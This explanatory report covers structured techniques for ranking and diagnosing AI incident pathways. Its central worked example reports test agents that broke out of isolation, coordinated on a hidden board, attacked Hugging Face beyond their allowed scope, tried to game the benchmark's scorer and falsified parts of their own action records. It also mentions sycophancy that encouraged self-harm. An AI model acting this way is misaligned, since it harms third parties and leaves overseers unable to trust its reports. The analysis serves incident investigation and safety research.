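# Structured methods for ranking pathways to AI incidents and failures

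## What does it mean to rank pathways to AI incidents?

Ranking pathways to AI incidents means ordering the ways an AI system might come to cause harm, so that people with limited money and time can decide what to prepare for first. For example, an official in a national government might have a list of five possible failures and enough money to prepare seriously for two. One is that criminals use an AI model to write convincing emails and get into hospital networks. Another is that a novice makes a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. A chatbot might also encourage a distressed user in a plan for self-harm, or a system that allocates welfare payments might repeat the discrimination in its training records and turn away people who qualify. Finally, an AI agent, meaning a system that plans and acts over many steps with little supervision, might escape its operators' control and attack other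 people's computers. Some of these failures have already happened in some form, and others may never happen. The official still has to choose two, and doing so ranks them above the other three, even if nobody writes the ranking down.

British officials already do something like this for other dangers. In the National Risk Register, they plot threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on a single grid of likelihood against impact, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes. AI failures are harder to place on such a grid because the historical record is short. Developers also cannot list a modern AI model's failure modes from a blueprint, because they do not build the model from parts whose workings they understand.

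### From a category to a pathway

An incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction caused harm or nearly did. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a model that can write persuasive fraudulent emails. A pathway is the chain of causes that leads from a property or use of an AI system to a specified harm. A scenario describes one course of events concretely enough for someone to judge its likelihood or severity. Touzet and colleagues recommend that a well-formed scenario include the hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, the barriers that might stop them, and the final harm.

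By that standard, "cyberattacks" is not a pathway, because it includes no starting point, steps or victim. By contrast, in one example that Touzet and colleagues work through, a developer releases a model capable of sophisticated phishing (fraud by deceptive message) without sufficient safeguards. The outcome then depends on whether somebody adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences catch the new method, and whether the attackers reach critical national infrastructure. The possible outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

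A different pathway in the same category begins with a model that finds unknown flaws in software. New models have abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. An official who learns only that "cyberattacks" ranked first does not yet know what to fund, because defending against phishing requires staff training and better checks on incoming email, while defending against newly found software flaws requires faster patching.

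Differences in breadth also distort the ranking. A category is always at least as probable as any pathway inside it, so a list that includes both "cyberattacks" and "a novice makes a pathogen with a model's help" favours the broader entry before anyone has looked at the evidence. Splitting "cyberattacks" into ten pathways would move each of them down the list, even though the underlying risks had not changed. Analysts can only partly avoid this by describing every entry at roughly the same level of detail.

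Developers mostly estimate risk by measuring what their models can do, but Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability is a source of risk, not a risk itself. A high score on a phishing test measures the hazard at the start of the chain, but not who would use the model, whom they would target, or what defences they would meet.

### Explaining an incident and anticipating one

Analysts use structured methods both to find the cause of a past event and to rank possible future events. Both tasks start from a list of possibilities, but the rules for each are different.

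In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to detect excessive sycophancy in GPT-4o. Casper and Mindermann recount that the model then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. An investigator might suspect that training had rewarded flattery, that the tests measured the wrong things, or that someone saw a warning and discounted it. Several of these causes may have combined, but only one full account of the event is true, whether it includes one cause or several. If the investigator has listed every possible account and made them mutually exclusive, their probabilities add up to 100%, and evidence against one raises the combined probability of the rest. This is why analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the best-known technique for this task, works by elimination.

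Anticipation has no single true answer, because all five of the official's failures could occur next year, or none could. If each had a 20% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and the chance of two or more would be about 26%. Evidence that the pathogen pathway is nearly impossible would not make the welfare failure more likely. Adjusting the five forecasts until they sum to 100% would therefore be a mistake carried over from investigation. Independence is a simplification, because if a powerful model with weak safeguards became freely available, several of the five failures would become more likely at once.

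The tasks also differ in how their answers can be checked. Investigators may be able to use server logs to establish what caused a breach. A ranking is harder to check, because it can still be the best one on the evidence even if the fourth-ranked pathway produces an incident next year and the top two do not. Similarly, one wet afternoon does not refute a forecast that gave rain a 10% chance. The tasks are connected because analysts can learn from a well-explained incident that a pathway is real and roughly which barriers failed along it.

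### Probability, severity and expected harm

Touzet and colleagues borrow a definition of risk from safety engineering, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A small calculation with invented figures shows how combining the two produces a ranking.

Suppose that in one year 4 out of 200 comparable hospitals suffered a serious breach that began with a fraudulent email. The base rate, which is how often an event occurs in a relevant class of cases before anyone considers the details of the present one, is then 2% per hospital per year. An official responsible for 50 hospitals should expect one breach a year. Suppose next that AI-written emails raise the rate by half, to 3%, which makes 1.5 breaches a year. Nine breaches in ten cost £1 million to repair and the tenth costs £11 million. Expected harm is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity, summed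 over the outcomes; where an event can recur, the expected number of events takes the place of its probability:

1.5 × (0.9 × £1 million + 0.1 × £11 million) = £3 million a year

Suppose the pathogen would cause £100 billion of harm. No class of past cases supplies a base rate. At a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected harm is £10 million and the pathogen ranks above the emails; at 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is £1 million and it ranks below them. The order flips at about 1 in 33,000, and it is hard to see what data the official could use to establish whether the true probability is higher or lower. The ranking therefore depends on a guessed probability and on a prior decision to measure lost lives and lost working days in the same currency.

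### Where the techniques came from

Much of the work therefore depends on judgement, and structured analytic techniques are meant to make that judgement more disciplined. They are step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's assumptions, evidence and reasoning visible so that other people can challenge them. The techniques come from US intelligence. Richards Heuer, a long-serving Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer, became interested in cognitive psychology in the late 1970s. He came to think that people are badly equipped to handle uncertainty, and that learning about their own biases helps them little but explicit tools can help a lot. He developed ACH for a course on Soviet deception in 1984, and in 2010 he and Randolph Pherson published a handbook of 50 techniques.

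The agencies adopted the techniques widely only after public intelligence failures. The attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken judgement that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction led Congress to reorganise American intelligence in 2004 under a new Director of National Intelligence. The director's office has since promoted training in structured techniques across the agencies. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, dates the growth in the techniques' use to the years after the Iraq failure.

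They sort the techniques into three families, following a US government guide. Diagnostic techniques make assumptions and arguments explicit; they include ACH and simply writing down every key assumption and questioning it. Contrarian techniques, such as appointing a devil's advocate, challenge the prevailing view. Imaginative techniques, such as structured brainstorming and writing alternative scenarios, look for possibilities that nobody has considered. The official could use a diagnostic technique to examine what the guess about the pathogen is based on, a contrarian one to argue that the failure at the bottom of the list belongs at the top, and an imaginative one to look for a sixth failure.

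None of this ranks the pathways by itself. Artner and colleagues, citing Heuer and Pherson, note that intelligence agencies write scenarios to outline several futures policymakers may face, not to predict which one will occur. Ranking requires more than that, which may be why AI researchers use the term more loosely than intelligence analysts do and include methods from engineering and forecasting. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) is the first edition of the agenda that Casper and Mindermann updated. It lists probabilistic risk assessment as used in nuclear and aerospace engineering, cause-and-effect diagrams such as event trees, and the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing those of others.

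### Acting before the proof arrives

The case for using such methods on AI starts from the "evidence dilemma" described in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Tegmark and colleagues add that mitigation may be impossible by the time such data arrives.

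A ranking lets officials act on some pathways and watch others, rather than choose between acting and waiting on AI as a whole, but it does not remove the dilemma. Watching can be useful. Casper and Mindermann cite an analysis of a ChatGPT discussion forum, where posts about attachment to the chatbot and emotional dependence on it rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the phenomenon. An official who had already listed "users become dependent on chatbots" as a pathway would have had a reason to look there.

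Tegmark and colleagues wrote in 2025 that structured techniques were common in nuclear safety, cybersecurity and flight control but "not yet widely used in AI risk assessment". Casper and Mindermann repeated this almost word for word in July 2026. The repetition is weak evidence that anyone had checked again, since neither edition includes a count of who uses which techniques.

Other evidence from 2026 supports a narrower version of the claim. Threat modelling, which maps how an adversary might use a system to cause harm, is on the 2025 list of techniques, and Bengio and colleagues report that many AI developers now use it. They also found basic grids of likelihood against impact in some developers' safety frameworks, and a version of probabilistic risk assessment adapted to advanced AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 international experts, appeared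 in June 2026. So the techniques are in use, and some are common.

Systematic comparison between pathways remains rare. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and concluded in September that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, with few methods for giving scenarios probabilities or comparing their importance. They point to a consequence in Europe, where companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI undertake to model systemic risks by "state of the art" methods. The code does not define that phrase, and specialists do not agree on what it means. These sources overlap. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, which works on AI risk modelling, is an author of both *Open Problems* and the paper by Touzet and colleagues, led a chapter of the *International AI Safety Report* and contributed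 to the 2026 Consensus. The description of the gap in methods is probably right, but it comes largely from people who want to develop the missing ones.

Analysts can compare pathways using experiments, incident records and expert judgement. Experiments include tests of what a model can do, attempts by testers to make it misbehave, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Experiments can measure one link in a pathway quite directly, but they cannot easily show the worst a model might do, because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound and some models now recognise tests and behave differently in them. Incident records show that a pathway has occurred from start to finish, and they are the natural source of base rates, though reporting is patchy. Expert judgement covers links that have neither experimental results nor incident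 records. Touzet and colleagues recommend collecting it through a formal procedure, with training in how to state probabilities and a panel diverse enough for individual biases to average out.

The official's two pathways draw on these sources in very different proportions. For the hospital emails, an experiment can compare the success of AI-written messages with that of human-written ones, and records can supply the rate of past breaches, so experts mainly have to estimate how fast criminals will adopt the tool. For the pathogen, there are no past cases to count. Laboratories have tested whether models help people plan biological attacks, but planning is an early step, and estimates for nearly all the later steps rest on opinion. A ranked list alone doesn't show that the emails' position comes mostly from measurement and the pathogen's mostly from judgement.

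## How does hypothesis elimination work on an AI incident?

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a procedure for choosing among several explanations of an event by looking for evidence against each one. Heuer describes it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. He wanted to correct analysts' tendency to pick the explanation they already suspect and look no further if the available information supports it. Decision researchers call this satisficing, which means accepting the first answer that seems good enough. Most of the same information may support other explanations equally well, but an analyst who examines only one won't find that out.

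In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack is a good case for trying Heuer's procedure because the first public explanation was plausible, but independent investigators later disputed it. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a target program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an improvised board, and roughly 700 of those joined the attack.

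On 29 July Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. In its technical report a month later, OpenAI similarly said the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded instead, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, and that stealing answers was secondary. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, mostly with the help of AI.

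### Listing the explanations and the evidence

Heuer's first step is to list every reasonable explanation before judging any of them, preferably with a group of people from different backgrounds. He thinks more than about seven are unmanageable. For the Hugging Face attack, four explanations cover most of the possibilities. The agents may have been looking for answers to their tasks, or trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. They may have thought Hugging Face was in scope, so that attacking it was part of the exercise. Or somebody outside OpenAI may have instructed them to attack, for example by planting text where they would read it.

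Nobody has published evidence for the last of these explanations, but Heuer warns against dropping it for that reason. An explanation without supporting evidence is unproven, and it is disproved only by positive evidence that it is wrong. In 1998 American intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. If India was hiding its preparations, analysts should have expected to see no signs of them, so the lack of signs was weak evidence that no test was coming. Heuer would keep an unproven explanation on the list until somebody has looked properly for evidence against it.

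In the second step, the analyst lists the evidence and arguments, including their own assumptions. For each explanation, the analyst asks what evidence should be visible if it were true, and notes what is present and what is missing. The two August reports contain several items relevant to the agents' purpose.

About two days before the attack, and within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They did not rely on this because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such scorer, and that the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the generated flags.

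Many of the agents also had tasks they could not do. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), yet these tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board.

The agents' instructions told them to use only one specified flaw in the target. Many of them acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face fell outside the task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. But the agents very rarely wrote about hiding their actions from people, and none tried to alert a human.

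Finally, Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, allowing more than one motive per agent. The analysts labeled 97 agents as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking a solution or other agents' records of past attempts. When they had to choose one primary motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%.

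### Filling in the matrix

In the third step, the analyst draws a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then works row by row, judging how well each item of evidence fits each explanation. In the matrix below, a plus means the item is about what one would expect if the explanation were true, a minus means it would be surprising, and a double minus means it would be very surprising. A zero means the item has no clear bearing on the explanation, and a question mark means the public record does not contain enough information to judge. The marks are judgements from the two reports, and another analyst might change some of them.

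| Evidence | Wanted answers | Wanted to understand the scorer | Thought Hugging Face was in scope | Followed an outsider's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents downloaded private files from another security benchmark | + | + | + | ? |
| 93% of tasks discussed on the board were ones no model had solved | + | + | + | ? |
| Agents very rarely wrote about hiding from people | + | + | + | ? |
| Agents could already generate the flag for any task | − | + | 0 | ? |
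| Primary motive was the scorer for about 60% of sampled agents, solutions or records for about 30% | − | + | 0 | ? |
| Instructions allowed only one specified flaw | + | + | − | ? |
| Agents wrote that the attack was outside their task | + | + | −− | ? |

The download of the private files doesn't show which explanation is more likely, because it fits all of them. Agents that wanted answers could expect to find them in a benchmark file. Such files can also contain records of earlier test runs, from which an agent might learn how a scorer behaves. An agent that thought Hugging Face was a permitted target might have taken them too. Heuer compares this kind of evidence to a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. He calls evidence diagnostic when it changes the analyst's view of which explanation is more likely.

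The figures on unsolved tasks have the same weakness. They are good evidence that agents went to the board because they were stuck, but they don't show whether those agents then looked for answers, studied the scorer, or entered a system they wrongly believed was in scope.

The column for an outsider's instruction is empty because the inquiry's answer on instructions covers only the task prompts and the requests that agents sent one another, and because the explanation is too vague to predict much. An outsider could have asked for almost anything. Wijk and colleagues traced a sample of messages back to their writers and estimated that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, so little of it is likely to have come from outsiders. This estimate doesn't cover text that agents may have read elsewhere on the internet. Instructions from inside the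 group were common, and an assignment from another agent was among the motives of 25 of the 100 sampled agents.

The fourth step is to refine the matrix by removing rows that don't distinguish between the explanations and rewording the explanations where necessary. The Hugging Face explanations need rewording because two of them can both be true. If 97 agents out of 100 wanted something from the scorer and 89 wanted solutions or records, at least 86 wanted both. An outsider's instruction could also have led an agent to think Hugging Face was in scope. Elimination works only when ruling out one explanation makes the others more likely, so the analyst has to ask what *most* of the agents *mainly* wanted.

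### Counting the evidence against

In the fifth step, the analyst counts the minuses in each column. The explanation with the fewest is probably the most likely. Pluses matter much less, because almost any reasonable explanation fits a long list of facts. For example, the explanation that the agents believed Hugging Face was in scope has three pluses in the matrix. It accounts rather well for their lack of interest in hiding from people, since they would have had no reason to hide work they thought was permitted. But the agents themselves said the attack was out of scope, which outweighs those pluses.

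On this count, the wish to understand the scorer ranks first with no minuses, and the wish for answers has two. Heuer treats the count as only a rough ranking because some evidence matters more than other evidence, and both minuses are fairly weak. An agent that expected the scorer to reject a generated flag still had a reason to want a genuine solution. The labels are also ambiguous because they put solutions and other agents' records in one category, and Wijk and colleagues say an agent might have wanted the records for some other purpose.

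The sixth step is to ask how the conclusion would change if the few items that drive it were wrong. The 60% and 30% figures came from labels by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect the labels in detail, and they found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. The 100 agents were also followers that joined at the peak. The agent that started the search for a way into Hugging Face had noticed a restricted dataset of another model's test runs two days earlier and thought it might hold useful information. That fits either purpose. Without the labels, the generated flags are the only evidence against the hypothesis that the agents were searching for answers.

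Heuer also tells analysts to consider whether somebody has manipulated the evidence. In this case, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though Wijk and colleagues found only small tests of the technique and could not rule out subtler ones. The agents were trying to fool the scorer and did not seem interested in altering the text of their reasoning. The evidence about motives is therefore probably less affected than the evidence about actions, but it still depends on the reasoning text being a fair guide to what produced the behaviour.

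The seventh step is to report how likely every explanation is, not just the leading one. Heuer notes that "probably" can mean anything from a 55% to an 85% chance, so it helps to be more specific. A fair summary of the matrix might give about a 75% chance that most of the attackers were mainly trying to understand the scorer. That figure would be a judgement, not a calculation. The summary might assign most of the remaining probability to the search for answers and treat a mistake about scope as very unlikely to explain the attack as a whole. It would add that nobody has properly tested whether outside instruction explains the attack.

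In the last step, the analyst lists in advance the findings that would change the conclusion. For example, people might read the first attackers' transcripts carefully and find that the attackers were mostly hunting for solutions, or investigators might trace a message to somebody outside OpenAI.

What a developer should fix depends on whether the agents were looking for answers or trying to fool a scorer. Keeping solutions off reachable websites would remove much of the incentive in the first case but do little in the second. Telling the agents truthfully how OpenAI would grade them might have removed the reason for the attack, but they could then have cheated without leaving their test environment by submitting the generated flags. Removing impossible tasks looks useful under both explanations.

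### Where Bayes' rule gives a different answer

Counting minuses treats every surprising item as equally surprising, which can put the wrong explanation first. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how. To compare two explanations, A and B, the analyst starts with the odds before seeing the evidence and multiplies them by a ratio for each item:

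odds after = odds before × (probability of the item if A is true ÷ probability of the item if B is true)

An item that is equally probable under both explanations has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, so it does not help an analyst choose between them. But an item can be consistent with both explanations and still favour one. If an item has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.3 under B, an analyst might mark it with a plus in both columns, but it favours A by 3 to 1, and deleting the row would lose that information.

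Suppose that a chatbot has given a user dangerous advice. Explanation A is a fault in its training, and explanation B is that the user tricked it with a hidden instruction. Investigators learn that only one user complained, and that the conversation was unusually long. Each of these has a probability of 0.2 under A and 0.4 under B. They then run the conversation again without the suspicious text and get the same advice. That has a probability of 0.4 under A and only 0.02 under B. If the three items are independent once one knows which explanation is true, their joint probabilities are:

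A: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.016

B: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.0032

If A and B start out equally likely, the three items of evidence together make A five times as likely as B, which gives A a probability of about 83%. But two of the items are less expected under A and only one is less expected under B, so an analyst who gave a hypothesis one minus for each item less expected under it would choose B.

Parts of Heuer's procedure can help correct this. He allows a double minus for very strong evidence, and suggests that analysts may write in each cell the probability of seeing the item if the explanation is true. Bayes' rule uses these probabilities, although his steps do not have the analyst multiply them. His sixth step would also reveal the problem. Without the repeated conversation, the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of B, so the investigators should check that experiment first.

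The matrix also has no obvious place for two features of the example. If tricks by users were ten times as common as training faults of this kind, the starting odds would be 10 to 1 for B, and B would still lead by 2 to 1 after all three items. If the user complained alone because the conversation was so long that nobody else had one like it, the two items are one piece of evidence, and counting them once would put A ahead by 10 to 1. Analysts can enter a base rate in the matrix as an argument, but pluses and minuses do not show how much it should count or which rows repeat each other.

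However, the results of Bayes' rule are only as reliable as the probabilities put into it. Nobody knows how often outsiders manage to direct groups of agents, so any precise figure for the Hugging Face attack would be invented. ACH can start without one. A reasonable compromise is to use the matrix to find the few items of evidence that matter, then try to estimate rough likelihood ratios for those.

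### Getting the evidence that would test a cause

A column is often empty because investigators lacked access, so it would help to decide in advance what access they need. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapted methods from aviation and other fields that treat an accident as the result of a chain of causes. Investigators can use their framework to generate possible explanations for an agent's failure and identify the information that would test them.

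Investigators can divide the possible causes of an AI incident into three groups. System factors are features the developers built in, such as the training data, the training method, the standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a web page with malicious text. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. These errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they result from system and contextual factors. To test these possible causes, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. Public incident databases rarely include sensitive material, such as an agent's written reasoning, because reporting is voluntary.

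The framework separates several contributing causes of the Hugging Face attack. The agents' false belief about the scorer was a cognitive error, and the transcripts and OpenAI's knowledge of its own scorer were enough to establish it. The impossible tasks were a contextual factor, which OpenAI could check against its records of past attempts.

The system factor is harder to check. OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and found that agents had received rewards after getting round the limits of their environment, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the runs behind the main model. Wijk and colleagues could not test this account, because the agreed scope of their inquiry excluded how the behaviour arose in training and they were unable to run the main model. METR has since called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data, according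 to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For now the public has only OpenAI's account of this factor, which is the one a developer has most reason to present carefully.

Access also allows investigators to run experiments, which can test a cause more directly than logs can. After the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is good evidence that the test conditions mattered, but it does not show which of the changes caused the drop.

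Even with good access, elimination can wrongly rule out causes that matter only in combination. Ezell and colleagues cite GPT-4o's sycophancy as an example. OpenAI wrote afterwards that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but might together have caused it. An investigator who tested each change separately could have ruled out all of them. Investigators can avoid this by including the combination as a separate hypothesis, but someone has to think of it first.

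### When language models rank the causes

The volume of material is another obstacle. The agents at Hugging Face left more than 70,000 messages and files, and Wijk and colleagues thought an inquiry without AI help would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. Engineers have begun to use language models for the whole task of generating and ranking explanations.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* describes such a system, which Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) built for the software of driverless haulage trucks at Volvo Autonomous Solutions. An investigation usually starts with a recording of several gigabytes and a brief report, which sometimes includes a guess at the cause. Language models, like the people Heuer described, tend to hold on to their first explanation. Seegers and colleagues cite a study of 48,000 simulated diagnoses in which agents rarely abandoned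 an early theory, even when later results contradicted it.

Their system therefore hides the reporter's guess from all but one of its language-model analysts. Conventional software first picks out the relevant signals and events from the recording, and a language model condenses them into a timeline and a summary of the truck's state. Up to five analysts then work from this evidence in parallel, each in a separate session. One builds a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into the combinations of conditions that could produce it. Another looks for less obvious causes, a third traces the code, and a fourth checks recent changes to it. The fifth runs only when the report includes a guess, and looks for evidence for and against it. Every analyst must list evidence against its own explanation or say that it found none. The system merges similar explanations, and a separate model rates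 them on criteria such as how well the evidence distinguishes them from the alternatives. Each explanation's final score also depends on how many analysts proposed it.

Seegers and colleagues tested the system on 12 past incidents whose causes engineers had already found and fixed, and compared it with a single agent that used the same model and tools. The faulty file appeared among the system's top three explanations in 10 cases, compared with 8 for the single agent. The system ranked the right file first in 8 cases, compared with 6 for the single agent. With only 12 cases, a difference of two could easily be luck. The system cost a median of $8.69 per incident, and the single agent cost $0.94.

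Finding the file is easier than explaining the failure. Two engineers judged whether any of the top three explanations correctly identified the defect. One accepted an explanation in 9 cases and the other in only 4. Across all 36 explanations, the correlation between the system's score and the engineers' average rating was only 0.02. That figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, since Seegers and colleagues say the scores are not comparable across incidents. But even within incidents, the ranking was not clearly useful. By the more lenient engineer's ratings, a correct explanation ranked first in 7 of 9 cases, compared with about 4.7 expected from a random order. By the stricter engineer's ratings, the system did no better than a random order.

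The system's score treats agreement among analysts as corroboration. Eight of the nine explanations that at least one engineer accepted had come from two or more analysts. To judge whether agreement is a useful signal, one would also need to know how often several analysts agreed on an explanation that both engineers rejected.

Agreement between analysts is stronger evidence when they make their mistakes independently. Suppose an analyst names the true cause 60% of the time and a particular wrong cause 20% of the time. One analyst's answer then favours the named cause over the alternative by 3 to 1. If three independent analysts give the same answer, the odds are 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1. If the second and third always repeat the first one's answer, right or wrong, the odds remain 3 to 1.

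The truck system is somewhere between the two. Its analysts use different methods and cannot see each other's work, so one analyst's early guess does not influence the others. But they are all copies of the same model, working from the same background documents and condensed timeline. If the timeline omits a vital signal, all of them start without it, and if the model is wrong about how a component behaves, running separate sessions will not correct the error. Three such analysts probably provide more evidence than one, but much less than three human engineers would. Seegers and colleagues did not measure how much the analysts' errors overlap, so the scoring formula's bonus for agreement is a guess.

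The bonus can also lower the rank of the correct explanation. In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and the person who reported it blamed the speed control. The single agent followed that theory and missed the defect. In the larger system, one analyst that had not seen the theory worked out that the truck had briefly gone too fast, which switched off the search for impassable ground. No other analyst found this, and the system ranked it third. In another incident, only the analyst that examined the reporter's guess produced an explanation that both engineers gave full marks.

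A better test of corroboration would use models from different developers and give them separately prepared evidence. Seegers and colleagues also asked two language models to judge the explanations. The judge that was the same model as the analysts accepted an explanation in 9 cases, while the judge from another developer did so in 5 cases. This is a small hint that a model may favour its own kind of answer, but the first judge may just have been lenient, since one of the human engineers accepted the same 9 cases.

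### From past incidents to future pathways

Heuer also intended ACH for forecasting. His worked example asks whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. That question suits the method because the possible answers exclude one another and preparations for an attack would probably leave evidence.

Pathways to AI incidents rarely have these features. The official's five failures can occur together, but a matrix with the five across the top would still produce a count of minuses for each. The apparent ranking would mostly reflect how much evidence somebody had collected against each failure. A failure that nobody had studied would have no minuses and would come first.

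Current evidence can also refute a precondition much more easily than a whole pathway. On 5 and 6 July 2026, after earlier trouble with agents in the same test environment, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses that its agents had used. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. An analyst could then have correctly said that the known route out was closed, but by 8 July agents had found another and set up a new message board. The pathway from a capability test to an attack on another company could use any route out, so evidence that one was closed did not eliminate the pathway.

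An analyst could have refuted the pathway itself only by showing that no way out existed, or that agents would not use one if they found it. Such a result would apply only to the models OpenAI had tested and would provide little evidence about a more capable successor. Elimination is more useful for narrower questions about a single link, such as whether a particular barrier failed because of a software fault or because staff misread an alert. The answer can change an analyst's estimate for that link, but it does not rank the pathway against the other four.

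## Do structured techniques improve judgement?

Experiments have produced little evidence that ACH makes analysts more accurate, although it does get them to record more of their reasoning. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer called the technique a "surprisingly effective, proven process". He based its design on psychology, but the controlled tests came later, and most were disappointing.

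A technique can help in several ways, and evidence that it helps in one way does not show that it helps in another. ACH might reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. It might also make conclusions more accurate, make an analyst's reasoning more consistent, or leave an audit trail that lets others check how the analyst reached a conclusion.

### Confirmation bias

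Heuer designed ACH largely to reduce confirmation bias. Lehner and colleagues (2008) tested whether it does in an experiment for the Mitre Corporation, an American research organisation. They gave 24 people evidence in stages, so that a hypothesis that looked weak at first gained support later. To measure bias, they checked whether people who began with more confidence in a hypothesis also rated later evidence as more favourable to it. ACH weakened this link among participants with no experience of intelligence work but not among those with experience, partly because the experienced group was less biased to begin with. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) points out that some people in the comparison group already knew ACH and may have used it. Neither result is reliable, because each of the four conditions had only about six people.

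Later tests were larger and no more encouraging. According to Karvetski and Mandel's *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020), Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias in an intelligence exercise. Maegherman and colleagues asked 191 law students to investigate a suspect who seemed to be guilty. Some had learned ACH, and the rest had only read about cognitive bias. Both groups mostly chose questions that might clear the suspect, and both thought guilt less likely after seeing the answers. Reading about bias may have made the comparison group careful, so the experiment doesn't show how ACH compares with no help.

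Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) tested the matrix itself in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*. They gave 161 university staff and students a problem with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence. Counting only the supporting evidence would lead to one hypothesis, while also considering the contrary evidence would lead to the other. Some participants saw the hypotheses across the top of a matrix, as in ACH, some saw them down the side, and some read the same information as text. Only those who saw the hypotheses down the side were significantly less likely to show confirmation bias.

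In a second study, the same team found that most of 62 Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias. If that is typical, ACH has less bias to correct than Heuer thought. But these analysts had no stake in the answer, and an analyst who has defended an assessment for years might behave differently.

### Accuracy

In 2000, Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, ran an early test of whether structured hypothesis testing made analysts at American military intelligence centres more accurate than less formal approaches did. Artner and colleagues report that it markedly improved accuracy in one of his two experiments and had little effect in the other. Folker concluded that analysis would benefit from more structure, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. An improvement in only one of two experiments is weak evidence for that conclusion.

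Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, ran a more informative test with 50 analysts from the same course at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly chose half to learn ACH before the task and told them to follow its eight steps. The other half worked however they liked and learned ACH afterwards.

All 50 analysts read about a man picked at random from a fictional region with four tribes: Acanda (5% of the population), Bango (20%), Conda (30%) and Dengo (45%). They learned how common each of 12 features was in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language or using social media, and which of those features the man had. They then gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe. Bayes' rule gives 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, assuming the features are independent within each tribe.

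The average gap between an analyst's probabilities and these figures was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without it. Random numbers would have produced a gap of 0.33. The difference between the groups could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 in favour of ACH to 0.11 against it. This range makes a large benefit from ACH unlikely on this kind of problem.

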